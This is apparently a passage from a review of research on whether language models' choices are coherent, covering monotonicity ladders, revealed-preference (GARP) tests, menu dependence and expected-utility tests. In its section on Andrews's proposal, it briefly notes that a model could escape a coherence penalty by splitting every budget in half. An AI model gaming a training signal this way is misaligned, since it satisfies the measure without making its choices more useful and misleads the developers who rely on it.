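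The alligator comparison produced one of the failures. GLM-4.5 Hybrid generally became more likely to choose the happiness as it became more intense, but the probability fell between the third and fourth steps and again between the sixth and seventh. The first fall may be a reaction to the wording, because the fourth step is the short original sentence and the steps on either side are longer and more vivid.

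Six models ran both with and without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell and the percentage with a statistically detectable upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
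| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

Reasoning raised the pass rate for every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid, but it lowered the share of curves with an upward trend for all six models. A flat curve passes the strict test because it never falls. For example, if a model always chooses the alligator, however happy the human is, its curve is seven zeros. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models giving the same answer at every step.

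Larger models didn't do consistently better. GPT-5.4 mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Ministral 3B, a small model without reasoning, scored 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, might make the smaller model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

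The pass rate also varied by topic. With reasoning on, it averaged 89% for ladders about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that plain noise would affect all topics equally, but these averages come from only four and three ladders, respectively. A topic whose ladders were much better or worse than the fixed alternatives would also have flatter curves, which are more likely to pass.

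### How often would a coherent chooser fail?

Ajayi and colleagues illustrate the strict test with an invented curve whose values are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. It fails because it dips from 0.50 to 0.48 on the fifth step. With 20 valid answers per step, the smallest possible dip is 0.05. A single answer can cause a dip of that size and make the whole curve fail, as when a model picks the ladder option 10 times on one step and 9 times on the next.

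They also give an example that passes, identical except that the fifth value is 0.65. Suppose the seven values of this second curve are a chooser's true probabilities, so the chooser is consistent apart from noise. If an experimenter collects 20 independent answers at each step, the observed curve will fall at some point in about 60% of experiments. With 200 answers per step, that drops to about 2%.

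Noise may not have caused most of the failures in the study. At a temperature of 0, repeated answers vary much less than independent draws, and the researchers report that models usually picked one option nearly every time. If a model always takes the ladder option on one step and always rejects it on the next, noise is a poor explanation. The pass rate alone can't distinguish a consistent contradiction like this from a single stray answer.

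The study's appendix describes two ways to allow for noise, but the main results don't use them. The first counts a fall only if the 95% confidence intervals for two neighbouring steps don't overlap. From 10 out of 20, a model would have to drop to 1 out of 20, so this test detects only the largest falls. The second resamples each observed curve 2,000 times and flags a possible real violation if fewer than half the new curves pass. By that rule, even the example that passes the strict test would be flagged, because only about 40% of its resampled curves would pass. It would be better to fit the closest curve that never falls, simulate noisy answers from it, and check how often they show falls as large as those observed.

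A fall can also occur without a preference cycle. If a model chooses one step over the alligator 80% of the time and the next step 75% of the time, it still prefers both to the alligator. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows this, because the better outcome may also have a more variable utility. A fall is much more serious if it takes the rate below 50%. For example, no single ranking can represent the preferences of a model that prefers the third step to the alligator, the alligator to the fourth step, and the fourth step to the third.

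The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% exaggerates the difference because the first figure counts individual answers and the second counts whole curves. A curve passes only if none of its six steps falls, so if each step had an independent 8.3% chance of falling, about 59.5% of curves would pass. Scoring the test within ladders as all or nothing also lowers its result. Across the 15 configurations that took it, models got all 42 answers right on only 817 of 1,500 ladders (54%). That standard is also demanding, but the result weakens the claim that models order each ladder almost perfectly and become inconsistent only when comparing it with something else.

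Ajayi and colleagues also report less strict measures. The best-fitting curve that consistently rises or falls explained 93% of the variation on average, and 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend. They also used the step number and the identity of the alternative to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder option and one in which it didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers. Models therefore respond to how good an option is, and the contradictions mostly concern small differences.

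### Do numerical valuations fit together?

A person choosing a flight might let an AI system estimate what each option is worth to them. The estimates need to be consistent in amount as well as in order. If a model estimates that flight B is worth $10 more than flight A, C is worth $10 more than B, and C is worth $50 more than A, its ranking is transitive but its amounts conflict.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), at Cornell University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave the models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also presented pairs of these items with prices and asked how much the second item's price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

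Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $350 for flight X and $480 for flight Y, and the listed prices are $300 and $400. X is then worth $50 more than its price and Y is worth $80 more, so the price of Y could rise by $30 before the person became indifferent between them. If the model gives $60 when asked directly for that increase, no single set of values fits all three estimates.

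The researchers asked 300 questions 15 times each and averaged the answers, which removes much of the noise. They divided the questions into nine groups by product and description, and tested whether any set of item values could explain the answers in each group. For five of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, no set of values could explain the answers in any of the nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups.

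The size of the error matters as well as the number of rejections, because more variable answers make an inconsistency harder to establish statistically. Qwen had fewer rejections but isn't necessarily the most consistent model, because its remaining error for hotels was 44.9% of the typical price, the largest of any model. Across the six models, the error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

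The two types of question gave significantly different valuations in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, the answers clearly favoured opposite options, so the type of question would change which option an assistant recommended. The researchers also replaced direct comparisons with a series of smaller ones that should add up to the same amount. The mismatches between the direct and summed amounts were usually smaller than those between question types, and their frequency varied widely between models.

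These are judgements about another person's preferences, so they don't show that the models' own preferences conflict. The test also assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally to that person, which is reasonable for small price differences but less so for rent. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and they note that people's stated willingness to pay also depends on how a question is framed.

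### Turning a cycle into a loss

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) used language models' intransitive preferences to construct money pumps and their incoherent probabilities to construct Dutch books. This shows that the standard argument against incoherence can apply to actual models as well as hypothetical agents.

A cycle in a model's measured preferences isn't enough to show that the model will lose money. A model that picks A over B when the choice costs nothing may refuse to pay $1 to swap B for A. The tester has to offer the swaps with the fee included and see whether the model accepts them.

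Noise can also cost a chooser money when its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a chooser prefers A to B but answers erratically, paying $1 to swap B for A in 70% of offers and $1 to swap A for B in 30%. A trader who keeps offering swaps will bring it back to its starting option after about five offers on average, having taken $2, even though two options can't form a cycle of strict preferences. So an experiment that takes money from a model should compare the loss to what a noisy chooser with a single ranking would lose. A model can also protect itself by remembering past trades, or by answering each question several times and following the majority.

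*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured how much money a model could lose through inconsistency, though in its forecasts rather than its preferences. GPT-OSS-120B made 14 related stock forecasts on each of 100 occasions, and the study calculated the guaranteed profit from betting against them. The profit averaged about 21 cents per $100 staked and was at least $1 per $100 on six occasions. Losses this small would matter to a system that traded constantly, but might never be noticed in one that occasionally recommended a hotel.

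### Why a good fit can hide contradictions

A model can fail so many tests despite high held-out accuracy, such as GPT-4o's 92.0%, partly because accuracy doesn't depend on how far each frequency is from one half. Suppose a model compares each of the seven steps of a ladder with the same alternative, and chooses the step with frequencies of 0.70, 0.80, 0.75, 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 and 1.00. The curve falls twice, so it fails the strict test, but a utility function that puts every step above the alternative correctly predicts the more frequent choice in all seven comparisons.

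The tests also use different comparisons, since randomly chosen outcomes are usually far apart in the ranking, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together by design. Ford and colleagues cite research showing a similar pattern in people, whose intransitive choices are concentrated among items they value almost equally.

Fitting a utility function averages over both orders of each question and over dozens of comparisons for each outcome. This is a sensible way to estimate a general tendency, but the tendency may not hold in a particular context, as Wasson and colleagues found with moral rankings. A fitted ranking therefore predicts well which of two very different outcomes a model will pick, but it is much less reliable for choices between similar outcomes or for how much of one thing the model would trade for another. The exchange rates between lives depend on those trade-offs.

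## Testing choices from budgets and menus

Most of the tests so far compare two options at a time, and fitting utilities to the answers requires an assumption about noise. Economists have an older test that needs no such assumption. They give a chooser some money and a list of prices, let it buy any combination of goods it can afford, then change the prices and repeat. Each purchase is evidence about every other combination the chooser could have afforded at those prices.

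### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

Suppose a model has 10 points to spend on rice and beans. When rice costs 2 points per unit and beans cost 1, written as prices (2,1), it buys 4 units of rice and 2 of beans, written as the bundle (4,2). At prices (1,2), it buys (2,4). It spends all 10 points each time.

At the first prices, (2,4) would have cost 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8. The model could have bought that bundle and spent the remaining 2 points on more food, so if it prefers more of both foods, it must prefer (4,2) to (2,4). At the second prices, (4,2) would have cost 8, so by the same reasoning it must prefer (2,4) to (4,2), but no utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

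The general rule, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), also covers longer chains of purchases. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. A bundle x₁, bought at prices p₁, is directly revealed preferred to x₂ if the chooser could have afforded x₂ instead, meaning p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁. It is revealed preferred to x₂ if a chain of such comparisons leads from x₁ to x₂. GARP requires that if x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂, then x₁ cost at least as much as x₂ when the chooser bought x₂.

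The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a single utility function under which each purchase was the best bundle the chooser could afford. That function can always be chosen to be continuous, increasing in every good, and concave, which roughly means that each extra unit adds less utility.

The theorem also provides a way to check. Give each purchase a utility u and a positive number λ, which acts as the value of one more point of budget. A utility function exists exactly when some choice of these numbers satisfies, for every pair of purchases s and t,

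u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

For the rice and beans, this gives u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. A computer can check inequalities of this kind for hundreds of purchases.

A single contradiction is enough to fail GARP, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) points out that detailed records of one person's choices nearly always contain some. Economists therefore also report the critical cost efficiency index. They multiply every budget by a fraction e when working out what the chooser could have afforded, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 8 of the 10 points each time, so the contradiction disappears once the budgets shrink to 80%, and the index is 0.8. An index of 0.95 means that some utility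 function ranks each purchase above every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper.

The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the model buys (4,2) at prices (2,1), spending 10, and (3,4) at prices (1,2), spending 11. At the first prices, (3,4) would also have cost 10, and at the second prices, (4,2) would have cost only 8, so the purchases violate GARP. But shrinking the first budget even slightly makes (3,4) unaffordable and removes the contradiction. Andrews proves that such exact ties have zero probability if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range, provided that the model spends its whole budget and treats each problem separately. It is therefore best to avoid round prices.

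### A high score from an early model

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave it 100 points to divide between two goods at 25 sets of prices. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They repeated each version 100 times at a temperature of 0. The index averaged above 0.997 in all four versions, higher than for the 347 Americans in a parallel experiment.

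The score hardly changed with temperature, or when the prompt gave the chooser a particular age or sex. It fell significantly when the researchers quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the budgets stayed the same. It also fell when the model had to pick from a list of 11 affordable bundles instead of naming its own. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) concludes from this kind of sensitivity that revealed preference tests are useful for diagnosing a trained system but don't show that it has a stable utility function.

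A chooser can also get a perfect score by following a fixed habit, without weighing up its options, as it could on the transitivity tests. One that always spends half its points on each of two goods, whatever the prices, behaves exactly like a chooser that maximises the product of the two quantities, so it never violates GARP. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* notes that satisfying GARP neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning. A tester should check that the purchases respond to prices, as well as looking at the score.

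### How often would random choices pass?

Passing the test means little if almost any behaviour would pass. Economists measure this by calculating how often a chooser that spends at random would satisfy GARP. For the two budgets in the rice and beans example, each purchase has to fall in a particular third of its budget line to produce a contradiction, so a random chooser fails only one time in nine.

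Contradictions become more likely with more budgets and less likely with more goods. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) give an example with a different pair of budgets, where random choices pass about 82% of the time with two goods and 95% with three. They also prove that for a fixed number of budgets, under mild conditions on prices, the pass rate approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

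This happens because a contradiction requires a loop of purchases, each of which was affordable when the chooser made the one before it. A random chooser usually spreads its spending thinly across many goods, so the cost of a bundle at new prices mostly reflects how prices changed on average. In any loop, at least one step leads to a bundle that is too expensive on average. That bundle is affordable only if the chooser happened to concentrate its spending on the right goods, which is very unlikely when there are many goods.

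In simulations with prices modelled on household shopping data, random choices from 10 budgets passed more than 90% of the time when there were nine or more goods. With 50 budgets, the pass rate still reached 95% at 20 goods. Making relative prices more similar made the test stricter because the budgets then overlapped more usefully. With 25 budgets, halving the spread of prices raised the number of goods needed for random choices to pass 90% of the time from 14 to 42. With ten goods, 97% of random choices passed when each new budget went exactly through the previous purchase, compared with 77% when prices were drawn independently, although the first design might seem stricter.

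Andrews grants that the GPT-3.5 test was powerful enough for its purpose, but suggests that richer tests might be more demanding. Crawford and Tian's results imply that richer tests should mainly add more budgets. People find long tests hard to pass. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) report in *GARP-EFM* that only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP across 50 budgets with three goods, and that the average index was 0.870. GPT-3.5's 0.997 came from half as many budgets and fewer goods, so the two scores aren't comparable.

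Random spending is also only one kind of inconsistency. A model might follow different sensible rules depending on how prices are written. A tester who suspects this should simulate it and check whether the test would detect it.

### Andrews's proposal for testing and training

Afriat's result is a representation theorem, which means it specifies exactly which behaviour some objective can explain. Andrews argues that researchers can use such theorems to test AI systems without labels, such as correct answers or human ratings. A computer generates choice problems, the model answers them, and researchers use the theorem to check whether any utility function fits the answers. If the answers pass, no other test of them could show a conflict with utility maximisation.

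Andrews describes three versions:

- For beliefs, the model gives probabilities for related events. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit that someone could make by betting against them, per unit staked.
- For preferences, the model spends budgets at different prices, and the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index.
- For both together, the model buys assets that each pay out in one state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. A theorem by Echenique and Saito (2015) determines whether one set of probabilities and one concave utility function for money can explain all the purchases.

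The third version is the closest to expected utility theory, because passing GARP shows only that some utility function ranks the bundles. Andrews found no published test that uses this version on a language model.

Developers could also add these penalties to a model's training objective, which would push it towards consistency without specifying what it should value. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways and counting contradictions between the answers. Testers should keep the model in one role throughout each batch, since there is no obvious reason why its choices in two different roles should be consistent, and assigning expert roles can lower GARP compliance.

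The proposal has limits, most of which Andrews states. A model could satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible utility function, so coherence can't replace other training signals. The choice of axioms also matters, because full expected utility rules out a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some developers might want in a system facing real uncertainty. The third version works only for payoffs in money. The model might also find an easy way to avoid the penalty, such as splitting every budget in half, which would bring its GARP penalty to zero without making its choices more useful.

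Aguiar and Kashaev raise practical objections. The penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways, someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and research on people suggests that the efficiency index depends strongly on how the experiment is designed. They trained a forecasting model on the purchases of 50,000 simulated consumers who satisfied GARP, and this training cut the model's error by 31% when it predicted real people's next purchases. The result shows that consistent examples can help a model predict people's choices, but not that the same training would make a model's own choices consistent.

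### Adding an option to the menu

A budget is a very large menu, and changing the prices changes thousands of options at once. A more precise experiment adds or removes one option. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, this must not change the preference between any two of the other options. If someone prefers the chicken to the fish, learning that the restaurant also serves pasta shouldn't make them prefer the fish. Breaking this rule is called menu dependence.

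This requirement differs from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which Tak and colleagues tested. In that axiom, the third item is a possible result of both lotteries, while here it is another option the chooser could pick. A chooser can satisfy either requirement without the other. A chooser that ranks lotteries by their worst prize violates the independence axiom, but its ranking stays the same however many lotteries are on offer. One that maximises expected utility whenever it has two options, but takes the middle-priced option whenever it has three, satisfies the axiom in every pairwise test, but its choices still depend on the menu.

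Menu dependence isn't always a mistake, because a menu can give information about the options on it. For example, a restaurant that serves excellent pasta may also have a better fish cook. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by stating everything relevant about each option and adding a third option that is plainly worse than the other two.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios described only by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models answered with one letter, without reasoning first. The researchers read the letter probabilities directly for the seven models with downloadable weights, and mostly used repeated answers for the other five.

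Each model received a score from 0 to 1 on each of several axioms. Every model got a perfect score for preferring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. The table shows three other scores and an estimate of risk aversion.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Dominated third option | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
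| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
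| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

The identical-portfolio score is 1 if a model is equally likely to answer "A" or "B" when both letters describe the same portfolio, and near 0 if it nearly always gives the same letter. Favoring one letter does no harm when the portfolios are the same, but it also affects close decisions. Among the models with downloadable weights, the order of the options decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of about equal utility. Four of the smaller models had a larger estimated position bias when they were allowed to reason first.

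The third-option score depends on how much the odds between two portfolios change when a third, worse than both, is added to the menu. If the odds change by a factor of r, the score is 2/(1 + r). A score of 0.5 means a threefold change, and Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means a change of about fifteenfold. Such a change doesn't necessarily alter the decision. If a model prefers one portfolio by 1,000 to 1, it still prefers that portfolio by about 67 to 1 after a fifteenfold fall. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't, which matters mainly when the options are close.

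The score also favours models with weak preferences, because their odds are closer to even and have less room to change. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score, but its answers respond least to differences in utility. When the researchers trained versions of it to respond more strongly to utility, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. The ranking in this column is therefore a poor guide to which model is most consistent.

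Buchanan and Foster's table only weakly supports their suggestion that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the third option are closely related. The correlation between the two scores across the 12 models is about 0.24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the most extreme position bias but one of the better third-option scores.

### Measuring and changing a risk attitude

The last column comes from fitting a utility function to the same kind of choices. The function gives each portfolio the value μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β indicates risk aversion, and all 12 models had a positive β. Their β values differ enough to change decisions. A model with Qwen 3 8B's β would choose a 10% expected return with a standard deviation of 30% over a 6% expected return with a standard deviation of 10%, while a model with Ministral's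 β would choose the 6% return.

However, the estimates can depend on the wording. When the researchers presented the same portfolios in a compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, enough to reverse its predicted choice in this example. The finding that Ministral is very risk-averse therefore describes its behavior with a particular prompt.

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have specific risk attitudes. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the odds that a chooser with the target β would pick each one, then adjusted the model until its odds matched. On new portfolios, a model trained toward β = 0.0045 had a measured β of 0.00456, and one trained toward 0.0001 had a measured β of 0.000087.

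Buchanan and Foster also penalised the model during training for favouring options in a particular position or reacting to a dominated option. An earlier version trained without these penalties had third-option scores of 0.59 and 0.36 for the two targets, while the final versions scored 0.80 and 0.95. This supports Andrews's view that training can reduce violations, although Buchanan and Foster taught the model one particular utility function instead of letting it settle on any consistent one. It also means a developer can largely determine the result of a later preference test, at least for one narrow kind of decision.

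### Why pairwise tests miss menu dependence

Menu effects appear outside finance too. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found poor transitivity and preferences that changed when irrelevant options were added or removed. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, tested four small open models on film recommendations built from a public set of ratings. The models violated independence of irrelevant alternatives in 30–59% of tests and transitivity in 5–13%.

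They also violated a related rule, Sen's α, in 37–65% of tests. Under this rule, an option chosen from a list should still be chosen after other options are removed. For example, someone who picks a film from a list of ten should still pick it when five of the others are taken off the list.

Part of the gap exists because some of these tests are easier to fail. A chooser that answers at random violates transitivity in a quarter of triples, but it violates Sen's α in half of tests when the shorter list has two options, and in more than half when that list has three or more. The models violated transitivity much less often than a random chooser would, but some violated Sen's α at least as often as a random chooser would with a list of two.

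A pairwise test can't detect this problem because it never presents a third option. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C in separate questions, but picks B when all three are available. Its pairwise choices contain no cycle, and a utility function fits them perfectly. Using that function to predict the choice from all three requires the extra assumption that the model's preferences don't depend on the menu. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities to choices between pairs, so the utilities' high held-out accuracy doesn't test this assumption. It is the most important assumption when predicting how an assistant will choose among twenty flights.

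A tester can check whether an added option changes a model's preference by choosing pairs of options, A and B, that the model is nearly indifferent between, adding a third that is clearly worse than both, and rotating all three through every position. Both how often the preferred option changes and how much the odds change are worth reporting. A second version can add an option that is worse than A but not worse than B. If the model then chooses A more often, anyone who controls the menu, such as a seller listing products for an AI shopping assistant, can influence the choice without improving A.

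## Testing choices under risk

A flawless ranking of sure outcomes doesn't show that a model values lotteries at their expected utility. To test that, a researcher has to vary the probabilities and check whether one set of utilities explains the model's choices at every probability.

### A test of the independence axiom

Suppose a model chooses a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45. The tester then offers it a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. Psychologists call this a common-ratio test because each probability in the second question is a quarter of the matching one in the first. A model that maximises expected utility and chose the sure $30 must also choose the 25% chance of $30.

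The first choice requires

u(30) > 0.8u(45) + 0.2u(0).

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 and adding 0.75u(0) gives

0.25u(30) + 0.75u(0) > 0.2u(45) + 0.8u(0).

The left side is the expected utility of a 25% chance of $30, and the right side is that of a 20% chance of $45. This holds for any utilities, so the tester doesn't need to know how the model values money.

Many people choose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45, but a 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, they switch because they distort probabilities. With parameters typical of human choices, an 80% chance gets a weight of about 0.61, a 25% chance 0.29 and a 20% chance 0.26, and $45 has about 1.43 times the value of $30. If $30 has a value of 1, the 80% chance of $45 has a value of 0.61 × 1.43 = 0.87, so the theory predicts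 that people will take the sure $30. In the second choice, the chance of $30 has a value of 0.29 and the chance of $45 has a value of 0.26 × 1.43 = 0.37, so it predicts that they will take the chance of $45.

A model that maximises the average payoff can't fail this test. It takes the chance of $45 both times, because the average payoff is higher in both the first choice ($36 against $30) and the second ($9 against $7.50). The test is most informative when the first choice is close, so the tester should adjust the larger prize until the model only slightly favours the sure money, then scale the probabilities down.

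Random variation in a model's answers can look like a violation of the axiom. Suppose a model's utilities obey the axiom exactly, but its log odds of picking an option are proportional to that option's advantage in expected utility. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the advantage by four. If the model takes the sure $30 in 75% of answers, it will take the 25% chance of $30 in only 57%. A tester who pairs up the answers will find the typical human switch in 32% of pairs and the opposite switch in 14%, which looks like a systematic bias even though the model has none. Better evidence of a violation would be a clear majority for the $30 option in the first question and a clear majority against it in the second.

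A real switch may still come from how the model reads the question. To check this, the tester can add a two-stage version. The game has a 75% chance of ending with nothing, and otherwise the model gets either $30 or an 80% chance of $45, whichever it picked in advance. If the model picks the $30 here and in the first question, but not when the tester describes the same options as a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, it has failed to combine the probabilities of the two stages. This violates the reduction of compound lotteries, not independence.

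### Why famous gambles need altering

The $30 and $45 gambles have appeared in books and articles for decades. A language model was probably trained on the question, the usual human answer and an explanation of why that answer is inconsistent, so it could reproduce either the mistake or the correction. A tester should therefore keep the structure and change the details. For example, the tester could ask the model to choose between 52 tokens for certain and an 85% chance of 71, and then between a 20% chance of 52 and a 17% chance of 71.

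Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found evidence in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models copy what they read about human choices. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That preference is not evidence that people like Tenits, since 12 is more than 11, but the models became more likely to choose Tenits themselves.

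In another experiment, the models received one of three research summaries about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The estimates in the summaries were that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily. The more loss aversion the summary reported, the more the models showed, even though the research described it as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which is close to an instruction to follow the research. Because the research was in the prompt, the experiment also doesn't show how much papers in their training data influence models.

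A model can still recognise a famous problem by its structure after a tester changes the numbers. The tester can measure part of the effect of this recognition by comparing the model's choices on the original and altered versions. If the model is consistent only on the original, it has probably memorised the answer.

### Comparing a lottery's utility with its prizes

Mazeika and colleagues tested lotteries more broadly by comparing each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. They defined the model's expected utility loss as the mean size of the gap across all the lotteries.

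For example, if $100 has a fitted utility of 0.8 and $0 has one of −0.6, a 50/50 lottery between them should have a utility of 0.1. If the lottery's fitted utility is 0.4, the gap is 0.3.

Across the models, this loss had a correlation of −87.4% with accuracy on MMLU, so more capable models came closer to expected utility. Even the best models didn't match the theory exactly, as the losses ranged from about 0.3 to 1.0. In the earlier worked example, where the variances of two outcomes add up to 1, a gap of 0.3 would mean choosing a lottery 62% of the time over a sure outcome that should tie with it, and a gap of 1.0 would raise that to 84%.

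A gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the expected utility of its prizes doesn't prove that a model violates the theory either, because the spacing of the fitted utilities needn't match the spacing that explains the model's attitude to risk. Suppose the fitted utilities of $0, $60 and $100 are −1, 0.6 and 1, and an even lottery between $0 and $100 has a fitted utility of 0.3 instead of the expected 0. The model still ranks $60 above the lottery, and utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 would explain that ranking. Showing a violation requires several lotteries over the same prizes that no single spacing can fit. A tester should find the spacing that fits best before calling the remaining gap a violation.

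A small gap is also stronger evidence that a system follows expected utility when the lottery's probabilities are unequal. A chooser that ignored the stated probabilities and valued every lottery halfway between its two prizes would still match expected utility on 50/50 lotteries, but not on lotteries with unequal probabilities, such as 10% and 90%.

Mazeika and colleagues also used implicit lotteries, which describe an uncertain event without giving probabilities. They report that the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. The correlation between MMLU scores and the gap from expected utility was −67.6%, weaker than for lotteries with stated probabilities. Implicit lotteries are closer to real decisions but harder to interpret, because a gap may come from the researchers' mistaken assumption about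 which candidates the model thinks are likely to win.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) directly compares models with and without training in reasoning. The researchers gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles adapted from classic experiments, each with a version for gains and a version for losses. They also varied the order of the options, the kind of explanation they asked for, and whether they stated the probabilities or showed a history of past payoffs. Each model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times.

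The researchers compared the answers with those of an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher average payoff. The leading reasoning models' answers (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the chooser's. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people are known to choose differently from the imaginary chooser.

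Matching a payoff maximiser is much narrower than satisfying expected utility theory, which lets a chooser value money however it likes. Consider a chooser whose utility for a gain is the square root of the amount. It obeys all four axioms, but it disagrees with the payoff maximiser on two of the three pairs:

| Options | Payoff maximiser takes | Square-root chooser takes |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100, or 34% chance of $96 | $100 (33.00 against 32.64) | $96 (3.33 against 3.30) |
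| 80% chance of $5,000, or $3,500 for certain | $5,000 (4,000 against 3,500) | $3,500 (59.2 against 56.6) |
| 10% chance of $7, or 20% chance of $4 | $4 (0.80 against 0.70) | $4 (0.40 against 0.26) |

A low correlation could therefore come from ordinary risk aversion, like that found with the portfolio menus. The study also can't test independence directly, because its first two pairs resemble halves of well-known independence tests and it doesn't include the matching halves.

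The order effects are clearer evidence against coherent preferences in the conversational models. Their choices often depended on which gamble came first, while the reasoning models' choices were almost unaffected. No utility function defined only over the gambles can explain a choice that changes with the order in which they are presented.

Conversational models were highly sensitive to switching from gains to losses, and reasoning models and people were much less so. This result is harder to interpret because Ge and colleagues count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice when gains become losses, as a payoff maximiser does. A risk-averse chooser might not reverse. It might take a sure $3,500 over an 80% chance of $5,000, and also prefer a sure loss of $3,500 to an 80% chance of losing $5,000, because that gamble is riskier and worse on average. Ge and colleagues would count this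 chooser as inconsistent even though it maximises expected utility.

In the history condition, a model saw 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of the probabilities. All the leading models moved away from maximising payoffs, the conversational ones sharply and the reasoning ones moderately, while people moved slightly towards it. Smaller open-weight reasoning models lost much more of their advantage than the leading reasoning models did, so their good results with stated probabilities may not carry over when they have to estimate them.

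The researchers attribute the split between the two groups mainly to training in mathematical reasoning. For example, the ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 7B behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. Comparing two versions of the same model gives better evidence than comparing models from different companies, although the versions can differ in other ways too.

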